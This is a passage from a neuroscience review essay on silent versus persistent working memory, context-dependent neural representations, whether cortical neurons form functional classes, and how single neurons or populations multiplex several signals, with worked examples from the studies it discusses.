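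Some evidence points the other way. In *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (2024), people remembered colours instead of tilts, and the researchers registered their main analyses in advance. The ping revealed both the cued and uncued colours, but the alpha rhythm carried a sustained trace only of the cued one. Alpha activity therefore can't explain everything that pings reveal, although the uncued colour could still have been active in some form that the EEG missed. It is also unclear whether an uncued item always disappears. In another pinging experiment, *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory*, decoding of the uncued item just missed significance (p = 0.051) and didn't differ significantly from decoding of the cued item.

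Magnetic pulses applied through the scalp may work differently from visual pings. Unlike pings, they affect how well people remember. Barbosa and colleagues found that the pulses also increased the variability of the EEG, as their simulation of silent memory predicted. But a coil that moves slightly between trials would increase the variability too, so this finding only modestly supports silent storage.

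Recordings from individual neurons avoid some of the problems with EEG. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, recorded 2,297 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys remembering the location of a target. No single cell had to fire continuously, because other cells could fire in its place. In one example trial, the combined firing of 253 units was above its earlier level in 57 of 60 intervals of 50 milliseconds. When the target was in a location that few of these units preferred, their firing was above that level in only one interval. Mozumder and colleagues warn that experimenters who test only such targets could wrongly conclude that persistent activity is absent.

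They also looked for moments when a whole population fell silent. If the cells stopped together, gaps in their combined firing would be longer than in data that mixed cells from different trials. They did not find longer gaps, and the firing was more regular than chance. However, the amount of information the activity carried about the target did fluctuate. During "off states", the cells kept firing, but the difference between a cell's response to its preferred location and its baseline response shrank by about three quarters. These off states were partly coordinated between the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

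Mozumder's results conflict with those of an earlier study, which MIT News reported in 2023. In that study, decoders could read an animal's memory when there was plenty of spiking but did poorly during the delay, and artificial networks matched the animal data only if their synapses could change over short periods. Differences in the number of neurons and the choice of stimuli may explain some of the disagreement.

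The evidence now favours continuous firing across the population when an animal is actively remembering a single item. But Mozumder's monkeys never had to put one memory aside while using another, which is where silent storage is most plausible. In *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, Muhle-Karbe, Myers and Stokes (2021) tested 50 people who switched between two memories. They found that the memory selected for the next decision was in an active state distinct from the state of the other, so both continuous firing and silent storage could be involved. Even Barbosa and colleagues accept that synapses and cells undergo lasting changes, which may help to sustain active memories.

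Expectations learned over many trials are a better candidate for silent storage than working memory. *Pinging the brain to reveal the hidden attentional priority map using encephalography* reports that a ping can reveal where people have learned to expect a target. The paper points out that no major theory attributes the maintenance of such learning to continuous firing.

### Smells and places

Evidence for the view also comes from experiments that kept the stimulus the same but changed the animal's experience or task. From the 1970s, Walter Freeman recorded from rabbits with a grid of 64 electrodes on the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smell. Each sniff produced a burst of fast oscillation with a similar waveform at every electrode. The burst was stronger at some electrodes than others, so its strength across the grid formed a kind of contour map.

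A rabbit's map for an odour changed when the odour's meaning to the rabbit changed. In one case, a rabbit learned to recognise the smell of sawdust and then learned the smell of banana. When it smelled sawdust again, the map for sawdust had changed. Freeman inferred that the maps depended on the animal's experience and on what an odour meant to it, not just on the chemical.

*Beta and gamma oscillatory activities associated with olfactory memory tasks* notes that the bursts grow when an animal is attentive. Attention could therefore explain a change in their overall size, but it less obviously explains a change in the shape of the map. Later recordings from mitral cells, which carry the bulb's output, support the idea that an odour's significance affects the bulb itself. Doucette and Restrepo (2008), in *Profound Context-Dependent Plasticity of Mitral Cell Responses in Olfactory Bulb*, found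 that these cells' responses to odours changed temporarily while animals performed a task that required telling them apart. In *Value-related learning in the olfactory bulb occurs through pathway-dependent perisomatic inhibition* (2024), an odour that predicted water for thirsty mice inhibited many mitral cells.

The stored-structure view easily explains why learning about banana changed the response to sawdust. The bulb uses many of the same connections for both odours, so learning about banana slightly changes the network that responds to the next sniff of sawdust. A supporter of the mixed view could say that the bulb encodes both the odour and its significance, but this wouldn't explain why the response to sawdust changed.

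Place cells in the hippocampus are a similar example. Each cell fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. When the context changes, the cell may fire somewhere else or stop firing, which is called remapping. In *Attention Enhances the Retrieval and Stability of Visuospatial and Olfactory Representations* (2009), mice searched for food buried in an arena with four cups of scented bedding. One group had to use location to find the food, and the other had to use odour.

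In a later test, the experimenters put the same scent in all four cups. The first group's place fields didn't change. In the odour group, fields that had coincided with the rewarded scent split into four smaller fields, one at each cup. Both groups had the same arrangement of cups and scents, so the current stimulus alone can't explain the difference. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from connections formed in training and how much from what the mice were attending to at the time.

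### Models in which context changes the landscape

Hopfield's original network has one energy landscape, and a cue only determines where activity starts. Several newer models let the context change the landscape. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Manifold Hopfield Networks for Context-Dependent Associative Memory*, describe two. In a model by Podlaski and colleagues, each context switches certain cells and connections on or off, so only the memories relevant to that context are stable. In a model by Betteti and colleagues, the input strengthens some stored patterns relative to others. Both need a separate stored item for every context or every memory.

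Li and colleagues' network learns the effect of context from examples. Its connections have a fixed part and a part that depends on the cue, so each cue produces its own landscape. The learned parameters stay the same. When they stored twice as many patterns as there were neurons, the network retrieved 64 per cent correctly on average, compared with 1 per cent for a classical Hopfield network and 13 per cent for a modern version.

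Results varied around this average. On a standard test with randomly flipped binary patterns, the new network retrieved 25 per cent at this load and the modern version 26 per cent. The "context" in these tests was only the damaged pattern that the network had to complete, not a separate room or rule. The model shows that one set of stored parameters can produce different attractors in different circumstances, but it isn't evidence that the brain works this way.

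### Categories as events

In *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain* (2026), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and Earl Miller, one of the neuroscientists behind *Why neurons mix*, apply a similar idea to perception. They propose that when someone meets a cat, the brain begins by using past experience to predict what that person will do and sense next. They reject the traditional account, in which the person first detects edges and sounds, combines them into an object, matches the object to a stored prototype of a cat and then decides what to do. In their account, the predictions start in areas around the inner edge of the cortex that help to regulate the body, and travel towards the sensory areas. By the time a new signal reaches a neuron, the neuron is already receiving other signals that affect its response. Barrett and Miller call these other signals its neural context.

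On this account, a category is a temporary grouping of possible actions and sensations that will serve the same purpose. Barrett and Miller describe a category as "something a brain does, not something a brain has". For example, a good pet cat should be soft and cuddly, while a good mouser should be quick and perhaps aggressive, so "cat" involves different features in each case.

They therefore wouldn't say that the brain stores the category itself. But their account still needs stored structure, because the predictions depend on connections between neurons that past experience has changed. They agree with the stored-structure view about how activity arises, and disagree mainly about whether "category" should refer to the structure or to the event it produces.

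Barrett and Miller give several reasons to doubt the traditional account. Feedback connections far outnumber those carrying signals forward from the senses, and they put the share of feedback among synapses in V1 at around 90 per cent. Feedback could therefore have a large influence, although a few strong synapses can affect a cell more than many weak ones. They also argue that feedback is already present when a sensory signal arrives, and that its slower rhythm could organise the response. The brain can also alter sensory signals before they reach the cortex, even in the retina.

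Their fourth reason is that neurons' responses change with context. They claim the brain could decode objects from incoming signals only if each neuron had a fixed meaning. This doesn't follow, because a linear decoder can recover a variable from a population of mixed cells, none of which has a fixed meaning alone. The changing responses support the claim that context matters, but they don't rule out a large role for signals travelling forward from the senses.

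Timing is another difficulty. Barrett and Miller list among the things their account still has to explain how some areas of the visual cortex respond differently to different categories within about 100 milliseconds. Predictions prepared in advance could explain a fast response to something expected, but it is harder to see how they would explain an equally fast response to a picture the person had no reason to expect.

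### Could stored structure explain anything?

The most serious objection to the stored-structure view is that it could fit any result. A supporter can say that the context activated a cell's latent structure if the cell fires, and that the structure is still there but the context was wrong if it stays silent. Another objection is that the view counts too many dispositions as representations. A newborn could learn any human language, but it would be odd to say that her brain already represents all of them.

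The second problem is easier to solve. Latent structure should count as representing something only if experience or evolution has shaped it for that content and the animal can use it without first learning that content. This excludes the languages the newborn will later learn but includes the sleeper's knowledge of Paris. To solve the first problem, researchers must name the structure, the input that should activate it and the expected response before they do the experiment.

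Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks' model meets this requirement fairly well. If researchers measured a time constant of 1.5 seconds in the relevant synapses, a memory that survived ten seconds without refreshing activity would count against the model. So would a uniform input that failed to reactivate the right cells shortly after they fell silent. Barbosa and colleagues' simulation also predicts that variability between trials should increase when a silent memory returns.

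Interventions could distinguish a synaptic memory from an attractor more directly. If experimenters briefly stopped all the firing that carried a memory, the memory would disappear if it depended only on that firing, but a synaptic memory should return when a uniform input arrived. If they reset the synapses during a silent period, a synaptic memory should be lost even though the firing hadn't changed. Both manipulations would have to cover every area that holds the memory, since an untouched area could restore it.

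A newer model by Mongillo and Tsodyks makes a more specific prediction. It relies on augmentation, a strengthening of synapses that builds up and fades more slowly than the changes in their 2008 model. According to *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory*, a 2026 commentary, blocking augmentation should make animals forget the order and timing of items but not the items themselves. A general loss of memory would not support the model.

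Barrett and Miller's account is harder to test because it covers so much of the brain, but it also makes some predictions. They expect that damage to the areas where the brain's predictions begin would make people's categories less abstract or less flexible, or make people rely more on sensory detail. A study would really test this only if it specified which change should follow from which damage. They also suggest comparing computer models of their account with models that use stored prototypes or examples, a comparison that would require them to state exactly how context changes the response.

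## Are most neurons specialists?

Calling a neuron a "reward cell" implies that it belongs to a group of similar cells, distinct from, say, "choice cells". If neurons fall into such groups, the encoding view is right to begin with single cells. But if each cell responds to its own mixture of variables, the label describes one cell in one experiment, and the population is a better unit of explanation, as the mixed and dynamical views maintain.

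"Specialist" can mean a cell with pure selectivity, which responds to only one variable, or a cell that belongs to a functional class, a group of cells with similar responses. Cells in a class need not have pure selectivity, since they might all respond to the same mixture of colour and shape. Cells can also have clear preferences without forming classes. In a large population of direction cells, for example, the preferred directions would be spread all the way round the circle, with no gaps to separate the cells into classes. Evidence against classes is therefore not automatically evidence against tuning curves. Most of the recent dispute is about classes, and researchers call a population that divides into them categorical.

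### A test for functional classes

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, looked for classes of neurons in the mouse cortex. They described each neuron by its response profile, a list of numbers giving each variable's effect on its firing. Each neuron is then a point in a space with one axis per variable. (State space instead has one axis per neuron.) If the neurons fall into classes, the points should form separate clumps.

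An algorithm called k-means divides the points into k groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its own group. The silhouette score then measures how well a neuron fits its group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the neuron's average distance from the other members of its group, and b is its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. Suppose four neurons have selectivities for colour and shape of (10, 0), (8, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 8), and the algorithm puts the first two in one group and the last two in another. For the first neuron, a is 2 and b is about 13.5, so s is 0.85. A neuron equally close to both groups would score zero. Posani and colleagues averaged the score over all neurons and chose the number of groups, between 3 and 20, that gave the highest average.

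K-means always returns groups, and it can get a respectable silhouette score by cutting a single long cloud into sections, so a high score alone doesn't show that neurons form distinct classes. Posani and colleagues therefore generated artificial neurons from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, which has no classes by design. The artificial data matched the real data in number of neurons, average profile, variances and correlations. They repeated this 100 times and calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the real silhouette score exceeded the average artificial one. They also removed neurons from a cluster if nearly all of its score came from a single recording session.

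In mouse primary visual cortex, some of the groups that looked convincing in the real data also appeared in the artificial data.

### Opposite answers from rats

Two earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions. In a 2014 study, David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland examined the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions about sights and sounds. The neurons' sensitivities to the task variables looked randomly distributed, and the researchers found no distinct classes of neurons. They proposed that a single population serves different purposes as the animal's needs change.

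In 2019, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues did find distinct classes of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that helps animals judge what an outcome is worth. Their rats made decisions based on an uncertain stimulus and the available rewards. Each class had a response profile that matched one quantity, such as confidence, in a model of the rats' choices. Neurons that sent fibres to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, mainly encoded one such quantity. In 2021, Hocker and colleagues also reported orbitofrontal subpopulations that encoded previous and current rewards.

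The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a heated session on the question at a 2023 conference, which Lorenzo Posani had helped to organise. The rat studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they examined different areas during different tasks. Comparing areas fairly requires using the same task and test in each.

### One task across the mouse cortex

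The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that trains mice on a standard task in many laboratories, made this comparison possible. A visual stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earns water by turning a wheel to bring the stimulus to the centre. The stimulus appears on the left in 80 per cent of trials in some blocks and on the right in 80 per cent of trials in others, so a mouse can learn which side to expect.

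Posani and colleagues analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions. For each neuron, they fitted a regression that predicted its firing from eight variables: the stimulus's side and contrast, the type of block, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. On average, the regression explained 16 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity, so the resulting profiles leave out much of that activity.

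Only three regions passed the test for clusters: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that receives signals from the upper limbs. Clustering weakened from sensory to cognitive regions, as ranked by how they connect to one another (a correlation of −0.63). The trend was almost the same (−0.62) when the researchers replaced the regression with each neuron's average firing in 16 combinations of conditions.

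The Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* (2026) quotes Stefano Fusi, a senior researcher on the project and a leading proponent of the mixed view, as saying that specialised neurons exist but are "the exceptions". The results support this claim if he means classes of neurons. They don't establish that most neurons are jacks-of-all-trades, because the test for clusters doesn't measure how many variables each neuron responds to.

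The evidence is also more limited than "43 regions" suggests, because the test required at least 50 neurons that responded to the task, and only about 20 regions had that many. The test could also miss weak clusters in regions with few neurons. The one orbitofrontal region among the 20 had no significant clusters, which seems to conflict with Hirokawa's finding. But the eight variables did not include confidence or the value of an option, so the test could not have found classes that depended on either.

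Even the exceptional areas don't fit the usual idea of specialists. Several other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex failed the test. In the primary visual cortex, some clusters depended on the type of block, others on whisker movement, and another on a mixture of stimulus side, contrast and choice. These clusters are not the edge detectors that Hubel and Wiesel described, and the task did not test for classes of that kind.

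Studies that showed mice a wider range of images also give little support to the idea that visual neurons fall into neat classes. SciTechDaily's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought* reports a 2019 survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex behaved as the textbook model predicts. In *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, researchers placed neurons with similar responses close together. Properties such as orientation selectivity changed smoothly across this arrangement in the primary visual cortex and five higher visual areas. So the primary visual cortex can look categorical or continuous, depending on whether researchers use the variables of a decision task or images.

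### Clusters between regions

Neurons that don't form clusters within one region may still form them across several. Posani and colleagues took the regions that had individually failed the test for clustering and pooled them into four larger groups of connected regions. Two of these groups showed clusters, most clearly the one for touch and movement, with a z-score of about 7. The prefrontal group remained mixed. When the researchers pooled all the regions that had failed the test, across the whole cortex, the neurons again formed clusters.

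Posani compares this to a map of voters' opinions, on which whole districts lean one way even though neighbours within them disagree. A label such as "visual" or "motor" can therefore be informative about a region even if finer labels for its cells are not. Anne Churchland, who helped produce the mouse data, told The Transmitter that such a brain would be easier to build, because growing nerve fibres wouldn't have to find precise targets.

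### What clusters do to dimensionality

A class of identical neurons adds at most one dimension, so a population of k such classes can occupy at most k dimensions. If neurons within a class differ, the population can occupy more.

Posani and colleagues measured dimensionality with the participation ratio. It takes the variance of the activity along each principal component, λ, and combines them:

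PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them. If clusters have random positions, the largest ratio to expect is

PRmax = Mk(1 + σ²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²]

Here M is the number of conditions, k is the number of clusters, and σ² is the variance among neurons within a cluster relative to the variance they share. With 16 conditions and four clusters of identical neurons (σ² = 0), the maximum dimensionality is about 3. If σ² is 1, the maximum rises to almost 8. Clusters therefore severely limit dimensionality only when the neurons within each cluster respond similarly.

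In the recordings, the participation ratio rose from sensory to cognitive regions (a correlation of 0.75) and was lower where clustering was stronger (a correlation of −0.75). This fits the mixed view's claim that diverse neurons give a population more dimensions.

The researchers also measured separability, the proportion of two-group divisions of the conditions that a linear decoder can learn. They first merged any conditions that the decoder couldn't tell apart in a region, which left between 5 and 16, and then tried 200 random divisions of these. In almost every region, the decoder learned more than 90 per cent of the divisions, where learning a division meant classifying about two thirds of trials correctly. Separability was as high in the primary visual cortex as in the prefrontal regions, so a population can have some functional classes and still support many different decisions.

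*Nature* published the study on 15 July 2026. According to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*, the study covers more than 14,000 neurons, and its title now uses "highly separable" in place of the preprint's "always high-dimensional". The new title is more accurate because separability was high almost everywhere, but the participation ratio was not. A region with high separability may also have failed to distinguish some conditions.

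### Monkeys that became more specialised

Whether a neuron looks like a specialist can also depend on how well the animal knows the task. Wójcik and colleagues trained monkeys on an XOR rule about colour and shape, and compared their prefrontal neurons with two model populations. In the random model, each neuron had unrelated selectivities for colour, shape and the XOR combination. In the minimal model, neurons responded only to the combination that predicted the reward. The real neurons' selectivity was randomly mixed at first, but had moved significantly towards the minimal model by the end of training.

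A neuron that signals the rewarded combination might just be anticipating the reward. In the experiment with new stimuli, the researchers addressed this by adding pink and khaki, which followed the same rules as the original blue and green. They examined activity after the colour appeared but before the shape, when the monkeys knew which rule applied but couldn't yet predict a reward. At first, many cells mainly distinguished new colours from familiar ones. Their selectivity then became randomly mixed, and finally moved towards the rule alone.

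The label "rule cell" also became more useful with practice. Early on, a cell's preference between the two rules with the old colours did not predict its preference with the new ones (correlation −0.15, not significant). By the end, it did to some extent (0.37). The researchers also reanalysed recordings from four other monkeys that had learned to judge whether two shapes matched. Their neurons had also moved towards the minimal model, although both answers could earn a reward.

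Saving energy might explain the change. Artificial networks that Wójcik and colleagues trained with a penalty for high firing rates converged on the minimal model, while networks without the penalty stayed mixed. Posani and colleagues are less sure that this pressure matters, since the saving could be small compared with the energy the brain uses anyway.

The monkeys' results seem to conflict with those from mice, which had also practised for a long time but still had mixed prefrontal neurons. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because the monkeys' task came down to a single yes-or-no variable. The tests also differ, and Posani's can miss specialised neurons. Suppose every neuron responds only to XOR, with response strengths that follow a bell curve from strongly negative to strongly positive. The profiles would then form a single Gaussian line. Posani's artificial neurons would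 form the same line, so the test would detect no classes even though every neuron was a specialist.

### Behaviours that go together

An animal's behaviours are often correlated, which can make a specialist look mixed. A neuron that fires whenever a mouse runs will also seem to respond to high speed. If the mouse usually runs along the walls, the neuron may seem to respond to places as well.

Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, used calcium imaging to record neurons in the hippocampus of 16 freely exploring mice, and compared each neuron's activity with 17 variables, including position, speed, head direction and contact with objects. They found that 25.8 per cent of the neurons responded to at least one variable, and 19 per cent of these appeared to respond to two or more. Many of the variables were closely related. For example, speed, resting, walking and running were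 related to one another in at least 92 per cent of recording sessions.

To separate them, the researchers used conditional mutual information, I(r;x|y), which measures how much the response r reveals about one variable, x, when another, y, is already known. If a neuron responds only to whether the mouse is running, its activity carries some information about speed. But once it is known that the mouse is running, the neuron's activity reveals nothing more about speed, so the conditional information is zero. After this correction, a large fraction of the apparently mixed neurons no longer counted as mixed.

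Part of that reduction came from rules the researchers had set in advance for variables that overlap or nearly duplicate each other. If a neuron seemed to respond to both speed and running, they counted only running. This avoids counting one response twice, but it doesn't show which variable drives the neuron. They also set a high threshold for accepting a response, to avoid false positives, so a neuron with one strong response and several weak ones could look like a specialist.

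Posani's regression partly guards against the problem by fitting all eight variables together, but it can't fully separate variables that rarely vary independently. Trained mice seldom turn the wheel the wrong way when the stimulus appears on the expected side, so side and choice are hard to distinguish on those trials. The regression also penalises large weights, which tends to divide a response between correlated variables and could make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The cluster in the visual cortex that combined side, contrast and choice might be an example.

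The second analysis avoids some of these difficulties because it left out choice and compared 16 conditions that all occurred often enough. The trend from sensory to cognitive regions remained. Correlated behaviour is an even weaker explanation of the monkeys' mixed neurons, because Wójcik and colleagues presented every combination of colour and shape, so a response to one could not be mistaken for a response to the other. The objection therefore weakens claims of mixing most when they come from freely moving animals, and much less when they come from experiments that vary each factor separately.

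### What a single task can miss

A single task can make neurons look more specialised than they are. If an experiment varies only reward, every responsive neuron will look like a reward cell. Older methods may have added to this impression. Liam Paninski, another senior researcher on the mouse project, told The Transmitter that experimenters who lower a single electrode into the brain can miss quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli. Concept cells may also look more specialised than they are, because researchers found them using small sets of pictures.

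Recording during only one task can also hide specialisation. If a region had ten classes of neurons, each used for a different task, only one class would be active during any one task. Its members might respond to that task's variables in many different ways, so the experimenter would find no classes, although recordings from all ten tasks would make them obvious. Simulations make this a realistic concern. Dubreuil and colleagues, cited by Posani and colleagues, found that artificial networks could solve simple tasks without distinct groups of units but needed such groups for complex ones.

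Posani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that the mice's task was fairly simple and that many of the animals had practised it far beyond the point of learning it. They reply that their test found classes when they pooled regions, so it can detect structure in these data. That is only a partial answer, because pooling also gave the test more neurons. Their result is good evidence that most of the tested regions had no strong functional classes during this task, but much weaker evidence about what the same neurons do outside it.

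### Many tasks, the same neurons

A better experiment would record the same neurons during many different tasks and vary the stimuli, movements and rewards independently. Researchers could sort the neurons into groups using half of the tasks and then test the groups on the other half. If the classes are real, neurons in the same group should also respond alike in the second half. Generalist neurons that respond alike in one task should often respond differently in another.

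Researchers would also need to know what kind of cell each neuron is. Neurons differ in the genes they use, their shape and where they send their fibres, and a functional class would be more convincing if it matched one of these differences. Hirokawa's cells that project to the striatum are an early example. In 2022, Bugeon and colleagues compared gene activity with neural activity in the mouse visual cortex. An inhibitory cell's position on a genetic scale partly predicted how its firing changed with the animal's behavioural state. But that scale was continuous, so even molecular types may not divide neurons into neat classes.

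## Can one neuron carry several signals at once?

A neuron with mixed selectivity combines several variables into one response, and they can't be separated from its spikes alone. In multiplexing, a neuron or population keeps its signals apart by time, frequency or spike pattern, so a suitable decoder could recover each one. Telephone engineers multiplex several calls on one wire by giving each call a short turn.

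Researchers use "multiplexing" both for mixed selectivity and for carrying several signals that are kept apart, as Groh, Schmehl and colleagues (2024) note in *Signal switching may enhance processing power of the brain*. For example, Drotos, Wajdi and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons in the inferior colliculus use multiplexing to encode features*, apply the term to cells in mice that respond to several features of a sweeping sound. Responding to several features would, by itself, only be mixed selectivity. To demonstrate multiplexing in the strict sense, experimenters have to find what keeps the signals apart.

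### Turns, phases and bursts

The simplest way for one neuron to carry two signals is to alternate between them. A cell that fires at 10 spikes per second for sound A and 30 for sound B could switch between the two rates when both sounds are playing. A downstream circuit could then recover both signals if it can detect when each one starts and ends.

Another scheme uses a slow oscillation as a clock. The theta rhythm has about six cycles per second and the faster gamma rhythm might have 40, so six or seven gamma cycles fit into one theta cycle. In John Lisman and Ole Jensen's theory, each gamma cycle is a slot for one item. A neuron that belongs to the patterns for items 1 and 4 fires in slots 1 and 4, and downstream neurons that follow the theta rhythm can assign each spike to the right item. Groh and colleagues mention that such theories might explain why people can hold only a handful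 of items in working memory.

Pascal Fries proposed a different use of the same rhythms, in which a receiving area is most easily excited at certain moments in the gamma cycle and so mainly receives signals whose rhythm matches its own. This selects one item at a time, while Lisman and Jensen's scheme keeps several active almost at once. *Theta-Gamma Coding Meets Communication-through-Coherence* reviews the evidence for both. Attention changes how closely the gamma rhythms of different areas match, as Fries's theory predicts. Most of the neural evidence for Lisman and Jensen's scheme comes from the hippocampus.

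Place cells in the hippocampus are a well-known case of phase coding. As a rat crosses a cell's place field, the cell fires earlier and earlier in the theta cycle. Huxter, Burgess and O'Keefe reported in 2003 that this timing indicated how far through the field the rat was, while the firing rate varied with its running speed.

Touch is an even plainer example, although the spikes are timed relative to the stimulus itself. According to *Synchrony-Division Neural Multiplexing*, cells in the somatosensory cortex signal a vibration's frequency by the timing of their spikes and its intensity by their rate. If the skin vibrates 50 times per second, a cell might always fire at the same point in the cycle, so the gaps between its spikes are multiples of 20 milliseconds. A stronger vibration makes it fire on more cycles, but the gaps are still multiples of 20 milliseconds. One neuron can therefore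 carry two signals at once, at least when both concern the same stimulus.

In 2018, Richard Naud and Henning Sprekeler proposed the burst scheme for pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. These cells receive some inputs near the cell body and others on a long branch, or dendrite, that reaches towards the surface of the brain. Input near the cell body makes the cell fire. If the dendrite is also strongly excited at that moment, the cell tends to fire a rapid burst instead of a single spike. Naud and Sprekeler count a single spike or a whole burst as one event. The rate of events then indicates the input to the cell bodies, and the fraction of events that are bursts indicates the input to the dendrites.

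For example, a group of cells might produce 200 events in a short period, of which 40 are bursts of three spikes and the rest are single spikes. That makes 280 spikes and a burst fraction of 20 per cent. If the input to the cell bodies doubles, there are 400 events, including 80 bursts, so the fraction stays the same. If only the dendritic input rises, there might still be 200 events but 80 bursts, which raises the fraction to 40 per cent and the total to 360 spikes. The spike count alone would not identify the cause of this increase, because about 257 events with the original burst fraction would also give 360 spikes.

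Naud and Sprekeler also explained how other neurons could read the code. Some synapses weaken briefly after each spike, so they pass on little more than the first spike of a burst and in effect count events. Others briefly strengthen, so they respond mainly to bursts. Zeldenrust, Wadman and Englitz (2018) confirm in *Neural Coding With Bursts* that bursts cross synapses more reliably than single spikes, and that how much more reliably depends on this short-term plasticity.

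The scheme needs a population of neurons because one cell produces too few events in a short time to give a meaningful burst fraction. It is also fragile, since a constant extra input to the dendrites made both signals harder to decode in the simulations in *Self-organization of a doubly asynchronous irregular network state for spikes and bursts*. Many neurons don't produce clearly separate bursts, but *Neural burst codes disguised as rate codes* (Williams, Payeur and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that such neurons could still use bursts and single spikes to carry different information.

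### Two sounds in one firing rate

The most direct search for turn-taking began in the inferior colliculus, an early part of the brain's hearing pathway. In monkeys, a cell there responds to sounds from a wide range of directions, and its firing rate indicates how far to one side the sound is. This works for one sound, but to indicate the positions of two sounds at once, the cell would have to fire at two rates simultaneously, which it can't do.

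Caruso, Mohl and colleagues (2018), in *Single neurons may encode simultaneous stimuli by switching between activity patterns*, trained two monkeys to look towards a single sound, or towards each of two simultaneous sounds in turn, which differed in pitch and came from places 30 degrees apart. The monkeys were correct on about 72 to 77 per cent of trials, depending on the difference in pitch, so their brains must have kept information about both sounds. Yet in 81 per cent of the comparisons, a cell's average response to two sounds was closer to the average of its responses to each sound alone than to their sum. If the cells really fired at this average rate, the monkeys should have heard one sound halfway between the two.

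The mean spike count over many trials can hide switching between signals. Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes for sound A and 30 for sound B. If it averages the two, its counts will be near 20 on every trial with both sounds. If it responds to only A on half the trials and only B on the other half, its counts will cluster near 10 and near 30. The mean is 20 in both cases, but with Poisson noise the variance is 20 for averaging and 120 for switching. A count from 16 to 24 should occur on about 69 per cent of trials if the cell is averaging, but on only about 10 per cent if it is switching.

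Each trial's spike count therefore provides some evidence for either switching or averaging. A count of 10 is about 11 times as likely under switching as under averaging, and a count of 30 is about 4 times as likely. A count of 20 is about 12 times as likely under averaging as under switching. If the trials are independent, these ratios multiply, so one trial with 10 spikes and another with 30 together favour switching by more than 40 to 1.

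Caruso and colleagues compared four possibilities for how a cell responds when sounds A and B are played together. In a *mixture*, the cell's spike count comes from its distribution for A on some trials and from its distribution for B on others. In an *intermediate* response, the counts follow a single Poisson distribution with a mean between those for A and B. In a *single* response, the counts follow the distribution for the same sound on every trial. An *outside* response is either stronger than the responses to A and B alone or weaker than both. They gave each possibility a starting probability of one quarter, then updated it using the counts. They tested only cases in which the counts for each sound alone fitted a Poisson distribution and the two means were clearly different.

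This left 363 "triplets" from 108 neurons, each consisting of a pair of single sounds and their combination. In 72 triplets, one possibility reached a probability above 95 per cent. Fifty of these (69 per cent) were mixtures, 18 (25 per cent) were intermediate and four were outside. Clear mixtures therefore made up only 14 per cent of all the triplets tested.

### Switching within a trial

A cell that switches many times during a trial spends about half its time on each sound, so its total spike count is near 20 and can't be used to tell switching from averaging. Within the trial, however, an averaging cell fires steadily, while a switching cell speeds up and slows down at times that vary from trial to trial.

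Glynn, Tokdar and Zaman (2019) describe a model for finding such periods in *Analyzing second order stochasticity of neural spiking under stimuli-bundle exposure*. Caruso and colleagues used it in this form:

λ_AB(t) = α(t) λ_A(t) + (1 − α(t)) λ_B(t)

Here λ is the firing rate at time t, and α is the weight of sound A at that time. If α stays near 0.5, the cell is averaging. If α stays near 1 on some trials and near 0 on others, the cell is switching between trials. If α swings up and down during a trial, the cell is switching within that trial. Of the 18 intermediate triplets, about five showed these swings, four showed stable averaging, and most of the others were unclear. The analysis used 50-millisecond steps, so any faster switching would have looked like averaging.

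A more serious limitation of total counts is that a model with switching and one without it can produce the same distribution of counts, as Marco, Groh and Tokdar (2024) demonstrate in *Modeling Neural Switching via Drift-Diffusion Models*. They therefore analysed the time of every spike in the two-sound recordings. In their switching model, each sound drives its own process towards a threshold. The first process to get there triggers the next spike, so every spike belongs to one sound or the other. They compared this model with a flexible one in which the cell never switches. The results fitted switching in 19.1 per cent of triplets, and suggested that the cells switch faster than researchers had suspected. In a conference abstract, Marco, Groh and Tokdar (2025) call the earlier evidence from long counting windows "circumstantial".

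### Two objects or one

Groh's group then applied the test for mixtures to recordings from the visual cortex. *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex* (Jun, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) reports on responses in V1 to two striped patterns. A third of the clearly classified triplets were mixtures when the patterns were side by side, but only 2 per cent were when one pattern lay on top of the other and they presumably looked like a single plaid. *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway* (Schmehl, Caruso and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difference in the motion-sensitive middle temporal area (MT), as well as mixtures in MF and AL, two patches of the inferotemporal cortex whose cells respond mainly to faces.

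The table gives mixtures as a percentage of the triplets that the test could classify with a probability of at least 67 per cent.

| Area | Two separate stimuli | Mixtures | Mixtures when the stimuli fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior colliculus | Two sounds | 67% | Not tested |
| V1 | Striped patterns | 33% | 2% |
| MT | Striped patterns or moving dots | 45% | 1.4% |
| Face patch MF | Two faces, or a face and an object | 32.5% | Not tested |
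| Face patch AL | Two faces, or a face and an object | 65.9% | Not tested |

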